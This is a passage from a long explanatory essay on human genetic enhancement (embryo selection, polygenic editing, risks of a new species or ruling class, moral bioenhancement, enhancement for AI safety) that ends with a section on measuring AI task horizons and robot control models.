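Common variants alone probably won't allow much larger gains. The blog post *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* calculated a maximum gain of about 6 points from ten embryos, using an estimate of how much of the variation between siblings any score based on common variants could predict. Gwern, in *Embryo selection*, put the limit at 9 points. Including rare variants could raise the limit, but to measure the effects of those variants, researchers would need to read the complete DNA of many millions of people.

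A gain of five IQ points is small for one child. One person's scores on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by about eight points on average, according to the blog post. Karavani and colleagues calculated that a child of average parents, chosen from ten embryos using a fairly good genetic score, would still have about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100. The gain would be easier to notice in a large group, because raising the average by five points roughly doubles the share of people above 130, from 2.3% to nearly 5%. But those people would be no cleverer than many people alive today.

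### Editing many genes at once

Embryo selection can only use the variants that the parents happen to have. Heritable genome editing, the germline engineering that McKibben warned about, could in principle add variants that neither parent carries. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, calculated what might happen if doctors could edit ten variants for each of several diseases:

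| Disease | Lifetime risk without editing | Projected risk after ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | Under 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

Editing five sites in the genome would lower LDL cholesterol, a cause of heart disease, by about five standard deviations. Visscher and colleagues cite calculations that a couple would need to choose from tens of thousands of embryos to change a trait by one standard deviation. They think editing tens or hundreds of disease-causing variants might become technically possible in about 30 years, though they call the practical prospects highly uncertain.

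Doctors could also use the same tools for enhancement. Visscher and colleagues find it conceivable that editing could one day cause large changes in height or intelligence. They did not calculate the effect on intelligence, and their cholesterol result is a poor guide to it. A few uncommon variants protect strongly against high cholesterol, so a handful of edits would have a large effect. Most variants linked to complex traits have an effect of less than 1% of a standard deviation, or 0.15 IQ points. At that size, a hundred successful edits would add 15 points, and 500 would add 75.

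A gain of 75 IQ points would produce people unlike anyone who has ever lived, but that estimate assumes that the effects of genetic variants keep adding up. Researchers have measured those effects only in people with ordinary mixtures of variants. Nobody knows whether an embryo with hundreds of changes, all meant to raise intelligence, would survive or grow into a more intelligent person.

The disease projections met immediate criticism. In a commentary in the same journal, *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell argued that the technology carries considerable risk and uncertain benefits. Carmi had also led the work on embryo selection with Karavani. The headline "Eugenics in Nature" ran in *Briefly Noted* in Biopolitical Times, which is published by a group that campaigns against heritable editing.

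Visscher and colleagues had themselves listed many of the weaknesses. They assumed, for illustration, that every variant associated with a disease helps to cause it. Often the real cause is a different variant nearby on the same chromosome, and editing the wrong one does nothing useful. If the two most important of the ten variants for coronary artery disease did not cause the disease, the risk after editing would be more than three times as high as projected. The environment could also change, or ordinary drugs could make the edits unnecessary. The table is therefore closer to an upper limit on the benefits of editing than to a forecast.

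### Damage and side effects

Editing tools sometimes make off-target edits, which change the wrong part of the DNA. They can also produce a mosaic embryo, in which different cells carry different changes. A clinic can test only a few cells without harming the embryo, so it can't be sure which changes the others carry.

In September 2026, a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University published a study that tested base editing on three genes in newly fertilised human eggs. Base editing changes single letters of DNA without deliberately cutting both strands. Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* reports that in some experiments every cell carried the intended change and the embryo developed apparently normally for about a week. But base editing also made unintended changes as the embryos grew, leaving some of them mosaic, meaning that their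 cells differed genetically. Large pieces of chromosomes sometimes disappeared, though less often than with the older CRISPR method, which cuts both strands. Egli concluded that the technique is not yet safe enough to use to make a baby.

Enhancing intelligence would multiply these problems because it would require far more edits. Suppose, for illustration, that each edit independently has a 99% chance of working without damage. The chance that a hundred edits all succeed is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the chance for each edit were 99.9%, all hundred would succeed about 90% of the time, so about one child in ten would still have at least one error.

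Even perfect editing would leave side effects from the intended changes, because most variants affect several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. Karavani and colleagues noted that variants associated with higher IQ are also associated with higher risks of autism and anorexia. But the people with higher scores in the sibling study reported better health and had less heart disease and related illness, so choosing one embryo for a few extra IQ points might do little harm.

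Farm animals are good evidence that stronger selection can push a trait far beyond its old range. A modern broiler chicken weighs about four times as much as a chicken of the same age from the 1950s, and breeders achieved this without gene editing. Selection for growth has also given broilers serious health problems. The behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer argues in *The New Eugenics Companies* that selecting for one trait in people would change others too, a side effect that breeders struggle to control even on farms.

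Scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original studies' participants, who were mostly of European descent. Variants differ in frequency between populations, and a marker that tracks the causal variant in one population may not track it in another. The new intelligence score kept only 64% of its predictive strength among African American children. At that rate, a gain of 7.3 points would fall to about 4.7.

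### Several generations in a laboratory

Some writers have proposed repeating embryo selection over several generations without waiting for children to grow up. Scientists would take stem cells from a couple's best embryo and turn them into eggs or sperm. They would combine these with eggs or sperm made from another couple's best embryo, choose the best of the new embryos, and repeat the process. Only the last embryo would be placed in a womb, so its genetic parents would be embryos that had never developed into people.

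According to the formula, choosing the best of ten embryos with a score that predicts 10% of the variation would add 5.2 points a round. Five rounds would add 26 points and ten would add 52. If a round took one year, ten rounds would take a decade, compared with about 250 years for ten ordinary generations.

These totals are too high, because selection gradually uses up the genetic variation it depends on. The scores also become less accurate with each round, as chromosomes exchange pieces and separate the markers from the variants that affect the trait. Unwanted effects on other traits would also build up, and nobody would see them in an adult until decades after the last round.

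The method does not exist for people. Scientists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but no human birth from such eggs is publicly known. Karavani and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the technology was not close to use in human reproduction. Growing human eggs this way would also matter for ordinary embryo selection, because a cheap supply of eggs would let a couple choose from hundreds of embryos instead of five.

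### What companies sell and what laws forbid

Companies already sell embryo scores. Genomic Prediction and Orchid focus on disease risk, while Herasight also sells a prediction of cognitive ability, according to EuroFertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)*. Herasight claims in *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* that its scores for 17 diseases are ready for use. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that professional societies have warned that such scores are not ready for clinics. Live Science (2026) found no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before a company may sell it.

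Companies can make the benefits for disease sound larger than the gains in IQ, partly because doctors define some illnesses by a cutoff. The blog post on embryo selection gives the example of severe obesity, defined as a body mass index above 40. Choosing among ten embryos might lower the index by only about one point on average, yet cut the number of people above 40 by nearly 45%. Someone whose index falls from 41 to 40 no longer counts as severely obese but is hardly any healthier.

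Start-ups that want to edit embryos are much further from having a product. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that tests editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos. One couple donated embryos carrying a mutation that causes bowel cancer in the woman's family. The company's founder, Cathy Tie, says she wants only to help people have healthy children. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that such companies are honest about their purpose, which he thinks is to improve babies.

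Another start-up, Preventive in San Francisco, has raised $30 million from investors including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says it is not rushing and will publish its safety results before considering trials.

Others openly aim for enhancement. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports on a June 2025 meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley, where participants discussed engineering smarter and stronger people as well as preventing disease. Stephen Hsu, a physicist who co-founded Genomic Prediction, told them that future historians would highlight the meeting as part of the moment when humans took control of their own evolution. His claim seems premature. One of the three editing start-ups Undark identified, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, one of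 whom, Tie, then started Origin.

The law treats choosing an embryo very differently from editing one. The United States does not regulate which traits parents may select for. Much of Europe allows embryo testing only for serious medical conditions. China and Israel prohibited selection for traits when Karavani and colleagues reviewed the rules in 2019.

Making a baby from an edited embryo is illegal in far more places. In the United States, Congress has long barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering such experiments. Biopolitical Times reports that scores of countries prohibit the practice, as does an international treaty, the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention. Scientists have repeatedly called for a moratorium. In May 2025, three international organisations for cell and gene therapy asked for one lasting ten years, but such requests have no legal force.

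In 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in China, ignored the rules and announced the first gene-edited babies, twin girls he had tried to make resistant to HIV. He spent three years in prison. The bioethicist Alta Charo told NPR she fears "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics open wherever the law is weakest. News reports have already linked Preventive with the United Arab Emirates. Visscher and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of respondents in India supported editing embryos for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed.

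Laws can therefore delay enhancement, but they probably can't prevent every case. Illegal cases would have a limited effect on the speed of change, because a few secret clinics could not produce millions of children.

### How quickly a population would change

If parents enhanced 1% of the roughly 130 million babies born each year, there would be 1.3 million enhanced babies a year, probably more than are now born through IVF. After 25 years there would be about 33 million enhanced people, none older than 25, equal to 0.4% of the world's present population.

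Enhancement could become more popular. If its share of births began at 1% and doubled every ten years, it would pass half after about 56 years. Most adults would still be unenhanced then, because most would have been born when enhancement was rare. Such rapid growth is hard to imagine while every enhanced child requires IVF, which is expensive and unpleasant for the mother.

Enhanced people would also have children with unenhanced people. A parent passes on half of their genes, so a genetic advantage of 5.2 IQ points shrinks to 2.6 in the children of an enhanced person and an average partner, and to 1.3 in the grandchildren. If 1% of births in every generation were enhanced and people chose partners at random from the whole world, about 72% of babies in the seventh generation would be enhanced or have an enhanced ancestor, but average IQ would have risen by less than 0.4 points. But people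 tend to choose partners who live nearby and have similar schooling, so the ancestry would spread more slowly and the advantage would stay more concentrated.

A family could keep its advantage by selecting again in each generation and marrying only into families that did the same. With ten embryos and a score that predicts 10% of the variation, four generations of this would raise the family's average IQ by about 21 points over roughly a century, to about 121, which is high but within the range of people alive today. Average scores in many countries rose faster during the twentieth century without any genetic selection, by around three points a decade, although psychologists disagree about how much of the rise reflects greater intelligence.

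Editing hundreds of genes could produce a much larger difference in one generation, but edited children would still take as long as others to grow up. If the technique became available in 2055, as Visscher and colleagues think possible, the first edited children would turn 20 in 2075. If parents used it for 1% of births each year from 2055, there would be about 59 million edited people in 2100, all aged 45 or younger.

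## Would enhanced people endanger everyone else?

People with a few extra IQ points probably wouldn't endanger anyone. The arguments that enhancement threatens everyone else assume much larger differences, which would require extensive editing or many rounds of selection. Enhanced people might become a separate species that outcompetes ours, or form a hereditary ruling class. Enhanced and unenhanced people might attack each other. Governments might also compete to produce enhanced soldiers and scientists. Each of these could happen without the others, so a good argument against one may not apply to the rest.

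### A second human species

In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the molecular biologist Lee Silver predicted that parents would seek genetic advantages for their children much as they now seek early schooling. He thought humanity would eventually split into two species or subspecies, the "GenRich" and the "naturals". In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), the health law specialists Annas, Andrews and Isasi drafted a treaty to prevent such a split, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. Countries that signed it would outlaw starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one with deliberate, heritable changes to its DNA.

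Annas and colleagues reasoned that human rights rest on everyone's membership of one species, so a technology that could create a second species threatens those rights. They thought only a body representing everyone on Earth could properly decide to redesign humanity. They also wanted the people proposing such changes to prove them safe, instead of leaving the public to prove them dangerous. But their draft treaty does not cover embryo selection, which changes no DNA, even though repeated selection in a laboratory might push a trait well beyond today's range.

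Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, doubts that parents' free choices could produce a second species. Any two people differ at about 3 million of the roughly 3 billion pairs of letters in human DNA, or one in every 1,000. A modern human and a Neanderthal differed at about three in every 1,000. Kornienko sets a lenient threshold for a new species at two in every 1,000, or about 6 million, and thinks enhancement is very unlikely to reach it. Five hundred edits, which might in theory add 75 IQ points, would be less than 0.01% of that number.

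However, the number of DNA letters that differ between people is a poor guide to danger. Most of those differences have no noticeable effect, but every edit would target a variant that does. Enhanced people could therefore differ greatly from others in ability even if the number of differing letters were far below her threshold.

Biologists usually give more weight to reproductive isolation, in which something stops two groups from having fertile children together. Living apart can cause this, but only over a very long time. Human populations on different continents lived apart for many thousands of years and remained one species. Kornienko guesses that enhanced people would have to live apart for about a thousand years to become reproductively isolated, even if editing greatly sped up their evolution.

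Differences in appearance can reproductively isolate a group faster. On the Galápagos Islands, finches from one island bred with finches from another, and their offspring had much larger beaks. The local birds did not find these hybrids attractive, so within two generations the hybrids were breeding only with each other. Enhanced people might likewise lose interest in unenhanced partners. But Kornienko finds it hard to imagine that no enhanced person would ever marry an unenhanced one, unless a totalitarian state was monitoring them.

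A geneticist could also create a barrier on purpose, for example by changing the genes that let sperm and egg recognise each other, rearranging chromosomes, or altering the DNA in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Each of these changes would leave the child unable to have children with most of humanity, and none would benefit the child. Few parents would choose that, and governments would probably ban it as a form of sterilisation.

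Parents would also want different traits. Some might choose musical talent and others strength, and even athletes need different bodies for different sports. Some might want a child pushy enough for Wall Street, and others a kind one. Enhanced children would therefore vary too much to form a single new type. This argument is weaker for intelligence, since parents who used the same company's polygenic score would all be selecting for the same variants. Still, a shared advantage in one trait would not stop enhanced people from having children with anyone else, and Kornienko's case against a new species is convincing.

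### What happened to the Neanderthals

Homo sapiens has shared the Earth with other human species before, and all of them are extinct. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, and the causes are still in dispute. Kornienko reports that researchers have found no substantial evidence that our ancestors killed them on a large scale. The evidence suggests that Neanderthals adapted less well to a changing climate, lost a competition for resources and partly merged with our ancestors. Our ancestors' greater capacity for cooperation and invention probably contributed a great deal to the extinction.

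Kornienko uses Neanderthals mainly to measure how different two human species are, but their history also weakens her reassurance. Neanderthals and modern humans had children together about 100,000 years ago and again about 50,000 years ago, and most people outside Africa still carry some Neanderthal DNA. Neanderthals still disappeared as a distinct group. One group can therefore displace another even when the two can interbreed, and it may not need violence to do so.

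The parallel is also loose because Neanderthals and our ancestors had evolved apart for about 500,000 years and lived in separate bands, whereas enhanced children would grow up in unenhanced families. Neanderthals also had no government that could tax the newcomers or pass laws against them. Their fate shows that a group need not be a fully separate species to displace another, but it is weak evidence that enhanced people would displace us.

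### A hereditary ruling class

Enhanced people could become a ruling class without becoming a separate species. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama recalled Thomas Jefferson's remark that most people are not born with saddles on their backs for a favoured few to ride. Fukuyama asked what would happen to political rights if people could breed some humans with saddles and others to ride them. He thought equal rights depend on the belief that everyone shares some essential human quality, which he called Factor X. Unlike the aristocrats who used to claim they were better by birth, an enhanced elite might be right to claim this about some of its abilities.

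Such an elite could maintain itself if wealth bought enhancement and enhancement produced more wealth. Annas and colleagues dismissed equal access as "pie in the sky" because they estimated that fewer than 10% of the world's people could get modern medical care. The historian Yuval Harari has imagined a small class of superhumans dominating an underclass of "useless" people. The political scientist Yelena Biberman discusses this forecast in *The Ethics and Security Challenge of Gene Editing* (Georgetown Journal of International Affairs).

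Kornienko considers growing inequality the most realistic of these fears but doubts it would be catastrophic. Even without gene editing, the richest 1% of Americans live about 12 years longer than the poorest 1%. New technologies usually become cheaper, and many European countries already provide expensive treatments to the patients who need them most. She also points out that almost any medical advance could widen the gap between rich and poor, and few people would ban all such advances.

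Heritable editing also works against a permanent elite because it happens in the embryo and can't be redone in adulthood. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in a 2019 paper, *Yesterday's Child*, that each generation of enhanced children would become obsolete as the methods improved. If prices fell quickly enough, a poor child born in 2080 could have better genes than a rich one born in 2060. To stay ahead, an elite would have to keep newer methods from everyone else for generations, which would be difficult in a democracy.

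But people can keep a class closed without a totalitarian state. Geneticists have found that some groups in India married almost entirely among themselves for well over a thousand years, mostly because of custom and family pressure. They remained the same species as their neighbours, as Kornienko would expect, yet the caste system determined who could own land or enter a temple. Families with enhanced children could also marry only among themselves if they came to see marrying unenhanced people as a waste of money.

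Nicholas Agar, another philosopher, has argued that enhanced people might harm others while acting morally by their own standards. Many people think it acceptable to sacrifice a mouse to save a human life, because they believe humans have a higher moral status. If radical enhancement produced beings with a higher status than ours, Agar wrote, they might think it right to sacrifice ordinary people in an emergency. The philosopher Allen Buchanan had already argued that moral status works like a threshold, which anyone able to reason about right and wrong has passed, and that greater intelligence brings no further rights. If he is right, greater intelligence alone wouldn't justify such a sacrifice. But the danger depends on what enhanced people believe, and past elites have readily believed they were superior.

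### Violence between the enhanced and the unenhanced

Annas and colleagues feared genocide, a worse outcome than inequality. They expected the new species to see ordinary humans as savages, "fit for slavery or slaughter", and thought ordinary humans might kill its members first to avoid that fate. They called this potential for genocide predictable, and described species-altering experiments as potential weapons of mass destruction. Yet they offered little evidence for this prediction beyond Silver's forecast and a series of novels by Nancy Kress. In Gizmodo's *Beyond the human race and human racism*, a critic of such views calls some of the people who hold them "human-racists".

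An attack by the first enhanced generation is hard to picture. Its members would start life as babies, scattered among many families, all with unenhanced parents. For about 20 years, they would face far more danger from ordinary people than they posed. Annas and colleagues recognised this danger too, and in the preamble to their treaty they express concern that others might deny the new people their rights.

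Family ties do not prevent massacres, though. In Rwanda in 1994, extremists killed at least half a million people in about 100 days, most of them Tutsi, although Hutu and Tutsi spoke the same language and often married each other. Kornienko similarly points out that racism has led people to treat others as a lesser subspecies without any genetic reason. Genocide does not require a real biological difference, so enhancement would be one more of the many divisions people already fight over. That is a reason for concern, but it does not show that this division would be deadlier than religion or nationality.

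Kornienko also doubts that enhanced people would want to harm anyone. Mathematicians reason far better than the average person, and professional basketball players are far taller and stronger. Both groups can easily meet and organise, yet neither has produced a supremacist movement. She writes that supremacist movements today tend to attract people with little money, education or status, and people with traits such as psychopathy.

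This comparison is reassuring about modest enhancement, which would produce people much like the talented people alive today, but much less reassuring about traits beyond today's range. A mathematician is exceptional at one thing and depends on other people for nearly everything else. Mathematicians' children are also usually less gifted than their parents, so mathematical talent does not create a lasting caste. People with greatly enhanced intelligence, health and lifespan might be better at business, politics and war all at once.

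Enhancement could also make very high IQs far more common. If IQ follows a bell curve that far from the average, only about 2,300 people alive today are at least 75 points above average. If parents edited 1% of babies from 2055 and each child gained 75 points, there would be tens of millions of such people by 2100. No society has lived with a group like that.

Her evidence about supremacists is also limited to people who join extremist movements and leaves out people who already hold power. The plantation owners of the American South were rich and often well educated, and they defended slavery for generations. A ruling group can do great harm by protecting its own interests, without hating anyone.

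### Enhanced soldiers and scientists

Governments might want enhanced people even if few parents did. *Genome Editing Dilemma* (Badea and Feeney, 2024) names several genes that an army might want to edit. Editing some might let soldiers manage with less sleep, and editing others might dull pain or reduce anxiety. According to the *Meeting report of the OECD conference on “Genome Editing”*, the gene-editing scientist Fyodor Urnov gave similar examples in a 2018 talk, including air traffic controllers who need only four hours of sleep and special forces who feel no pain.

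Some of these changes would make people bad soldiers. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly without noticing, and many die young. A soldier who didn't notice a wound could bleed to death.

There is little public evidence that any government is trying to create genetically enhanced soldiers. Biberman quotes a biographer of Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, who wrote that the US military's research agency had a project with her laboratory to study how to create them. Some people have claimed that China may have begun tests on humans to enhance its troops. But Badea and Feeney report "no actionable intelligence" on current work to create a super soldier. American intelligence agencies listed gene editing as a weapon of mass destruction in 2016, but they were warning about harmful biological agents, a danger that should be classed with engineered pandemics.

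Kornienko thinks creating genetically enhanced soldiers is impractical even for a dictatorship, because a programme that began today would produce no soldiers for 20 years. That delay alone might not deter a government, since the United States began developing the F-35 fighter aircraft in the 1990s and first declared it ready for combat in 2015. A stronger objection is that armies have quicker methods, such as modafinil, a drug that helps pilots stay awake (Evans, Gross and Shandler, *Enhancing Soldiers for Future Warfare*, 2025). A general who wanted tireless soldiers would probably use drugs now, or robots later, rather than wait for enhanced children to grow up.

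Enhanced scientists might be more tempting, since a scientist can be useful for 40 years. Suppose a country with 10 million births a year paid for embryo selection in a tenth of them, and each of those children gained five IQ points. If IQ follows a bell curve, the share of those children with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 0.14% to 0.38%. The country would gain about 2,500 such people a year, on top of the 13,500 it would have had anyway. Better schools might find as many neglected talents among children already alive.

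Biberman worries about the security dilemma, in which each state arms itself because it distrusts the others, and all end up less safe. A race to enhance people could lead governments to skip safety tests. A government might even start a war early because it feared what a rival's enhanced generation would do as adults. In this case, enhancement would raise the risk of an ordinary war even if the enhanced people never attacked anyone.

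The 20-year delay would also give governments time to negotiate. Badea and Feeney want a legally binding inspection system that draws on the one for nuclear material. They admit full control may be impossible, because the equipment and skills are widely available and biological material is far easier to obtain than plutonium.

### If only a dictatorship could do it

Kornienko concludes that only a totalitarian state with extreme control over reproduction could create a superhuman species. If so, a new species is at most as likely as such a state, and probably much less likely, because the state would also have to choose to create one and stay in power for generations.

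Governments, including some democracies, have controlled reproduction before. The United States and Sweden each sterilised tens of thousands of people under eugenic laws in the twentieth century, many of them against their will. But preventing births is much easier than making millions of women carry engineered embryos.

A totalitarian state that nobody could ever remove would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition. Most dictatorships end when the ruler dies or the army changes sides. A regime that could lengthen its ruler's life, or choose embryos for obedience, might avoid both. Enhancement could therefore matter most by making tyranny permanent, even if it never produced a new species. This is speculation, since nobody knows whether any combination of genes would make people obedient.

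Kornienko also argues that fear of a dictatorship is a poor reason to ban editing. She imagines a regime taking power in a world where governments have permitted editing, and in one where they have banned it. The regime creates superhumans in both cases, lifting or ignoring the ban if there is one.

Her comparison assumes that the regime would find the technology equally advanced in both histories. If legal clinics had spent 30 years improving it, the regime would inherit trained staff and good evidence about which edits work. After a long ban, it might have to build up most of this itself, and each test would last until a child grew up. A ban could therefore delay the danger, though it would also delay the prevention of serious diseases.

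### Making people better

Some philosophers share Hawking's view that people need enhancement to survive their own technology. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu argue that human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools and is poorly suited to a world with nuclear and biological weapons. They therefore want research into moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, genes or other biological means to strengthen altruism and the sense of fairness.

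Their argument starts from the claim that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get a chance to save as many. A life depends on many conditions, and removing any one of them ends it. The most extreme harm, which they call Ultimate Harm, is an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Nobody can do an equal amount of good, because no single act can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever.

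They add that even if only a tiny fraction of people wanted to cause such harm, a large population would contain some of them. Greater intelligence would then be dangerous in one respect, because faster science would give those people access to better weapons. On this view, which is separate from the worry about displacement, even well-meaning enhanced scientists could endanger everyone by making discoveries that other people misuse.

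The same reasoning applies to some dangers that already kill people. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* distinguishes weapons, which people build to destroy, from climate change and the spread of animal diseases to humans, which continue partly because people are too apathetic to change their behaviour. More altruistic people might accept higher fuel prices to help strangers not yet born.

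The philosopher John Harris objected in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that moral improvement must consist largely of thinking better. He also feared that biological methods would take away people's freedom to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu replied that a person who reliably does right for good reasons is no less free than one who sometimes fails. They also denied wanting to pause intelligence research, since finding the treatments they hope for requires more science.

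A more practical problem is who would be in charge. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014) points out that morally flawed people would have to design the programme, so their flaws would shape it. In *Better living through chemistry*, Sparrow similarly argues that any technology for shaping people's behaviour and dispositions is much more likely to serve bad purposes than good ones. The obedience a dictator might want could turn out to be uncomfortably similar to the cooperativeness Persson and Savulescu want.

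Incomplete coverage is another difficulty. If one person in a million would destroy the world given the chance, there are about 8,000 such people today. A treatment that always worked but reached a random 90% of the population would still leave about 800 of them untreated, and Persson and Savulescu's own argument implies that one could be enough to destroy the world. The real number would probably be higher than 800, because the people who most needed the treatment would be the least likely to accept it.

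Genetic methods would also take generations. Taylor (2023) argues in *Biotechnology's Potential Impact on the Cycles of Civilization* that only heritable editing could change human behaviour enough to make civilisation sustainable. He traces civilisation's problems to fear, anger, disgust, contempt and greed, and wants to broaden and deepen people's intellects. But embryo editing could not change people who are already alive, and they include most of the politicians and voters who will decide this century's emissions.

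### Shorter people and a warmer planet

*Human Engineering and Climate Change*, published in 2012 by the philosophers Matthew Liao, Anders Sandberg and Rebecca Roache, is the best-known proposal for using enhancement against climate change. Most of their suggestions were ways to cut emissions, although Taylor describes the proposal as a plan to adapt people to a harsher climate. They suggested that volunteers could take something that made red meat unpleasant to eat, since cattle produce a lot of methane. They also suggested drugs that increase empathy, and better access to cognitive enhancement, because birth rates tend to fall as women become better educated.

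Their most startling idea was to make people smaller. Shorter people eat less, use less cloth and wear out shoes and carpets more slowly. Liao and his co-authors estimated that making Americans 15 centimetres shorter would reduce their body mass by roughly a quarter and the energy their bodies need by 15 to 18%. Parents could achieve some of this by choosing embryos likely to become short adults. The group wanted every measure to be voluntary, perhaps encouraged by tax breaks, and said they were offering ideas for discussion.

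Choosing shorter embryos is the only one of these proposals that would count as genetic enhancement here, and even that stretches the term. It would also do little about warming this century. Most emissions come from energy and industry, not from what human bodies consume, and a short person still needs a heated house and may drive the same car. Making a population shorter would also take much longer than replacing coal power stations, because it would happen only as new generations replaced older ones.

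### Raising people to make AI safe

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supports genetic enhancement as a defence against AI. He thinks making a superintelligent AI safe may be too hard for the people now working on it. He therefore wants society to develop methods that would let parents have far more intelligent children, some of whom might grow up to solve the problem.

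Ordinary embryo selection would not help much with AI safety. A five-point gain in 1% of the world's births would increase the yearly number of children with IQs above 145 by less than 2%. Benson-Tilsen is interested in stronger methods, such as extensive editing or repeated selection, which could produce people with a level of intelligence that is now extremely rare. Solving a difficult scientific problem may depend more on a few such people than on thousands who are merely very clever, but nobody knows whether this is true of AI safety.

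One objection is that superintelligent AI would arrive before the children grew up. A child conceived today will be about 25 before starting serious research, and embryo editing may be 30 years away. The table shows the chance that superintelligent AI has not arrived by the time the first enhanced researchers start work, using three invented figures for its chance of arriving in any one year.

| Yearly chance that superintelligent AI arrives | Not here after 25 years (selection now) | Not here after 55 years (editing in 30 years) |
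|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 33% |
| 5% | 28% | 6% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.3% |

Anyone who expects such AI within a decade should therefore put little hope in enhanced children. Benson-Tilsen has argued against confident forecasts that it will arrive so soon, and he thinks the effort could still help if AI progress slows or governments halt it. But a halt would have to last decades, and governments able to enforce one for that long would already have removed much of the immediate danger.

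Enhanced researchers might also choose work other than AI safety. The companies building AI would compete to hire them, and a person clever enough to make a superintelligent machine safe could probably help build one sooner. Persson and Savulescu's warning about raising intelligence without improving morals applies equally to this plan.

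## What can AI-run robots do, and what would they need to manage without people?

AI systems can now finish some programming jobs that take a skilled person a full working day, but most humanoid robots still do little useful work. To manage without people, machines would need good software and capable bodies. They would also need to run power stations, mines and chip factories, and repair everything that broke.

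### How fast the software has improved

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve showing how the system's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The system's task horizon at 50% success is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the system can manage, not how long it can work unsupervised. AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

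*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives an average doubling time of 196 days, or about seven months, for 2019 to 2025. A doubling time of about four months fits more recent models better.

The highest figures are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Fithian reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier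 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on checkable tasks continued, but METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

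AI systems are also improving at real work, but from a lower level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on in-house research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculated that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He estimated that projections from METR's trend are 33 times too high for OpenAI. Part of that gap is because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well may work up to ten times faster. Even so, success on METR tasks that take many hours clearly doesn't mean that a company can leave an AI system alone for a day.

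None of these tasks requires a body. An AI system that can write a factory's software may still be unable to tighten a loose bolt there.

### From pictures to movement

Many researchers now control robots with a vision-language-action model, an AI system that turns camera images and a written instruction into movement. The model converts the images, the instruction and the robot's current joint positions into numbers, then uses them to calculate a short series of movements, expressed, for example, as target positions for each joint over the next second. The motors carry out some of these movements, the cameras take new pictures, and the model calculates again. If a cup slips, the next pictures show it in a new place, and the model can correct the robot's grip.

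Developers often start with a model already trained on pictures and text from the internet, so it can recognise a cup and interpret "put it in the sink". They then train it on recordings of people steering robots by remote control. Each recording pairs camera footage with the movements the person made the robot perform, and training adjusts the model until it moves the robot in a similar way.

This method has two weaknesses. The internet has an enormous amount of text but very few recordings of robot movements, so people have to make them. Small mistakes can also lead the robot into positions that the recordings don't include, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Trial and error can help, but practising with real objects is slow and breaks things, and it is harder for a computer to check whether a shirt is folded properly than whether a sum is correct.

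Damon Binder writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that robots trained on such recordings can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. He doesn't say how often they succeed. A manufacturer's video of a robot folding a shirt shows that it can do so at least once, but leaves out the failed attempts. A better test would be to put the robot in a home its developers had never seen, count every attempt, and record each time a person had to help.

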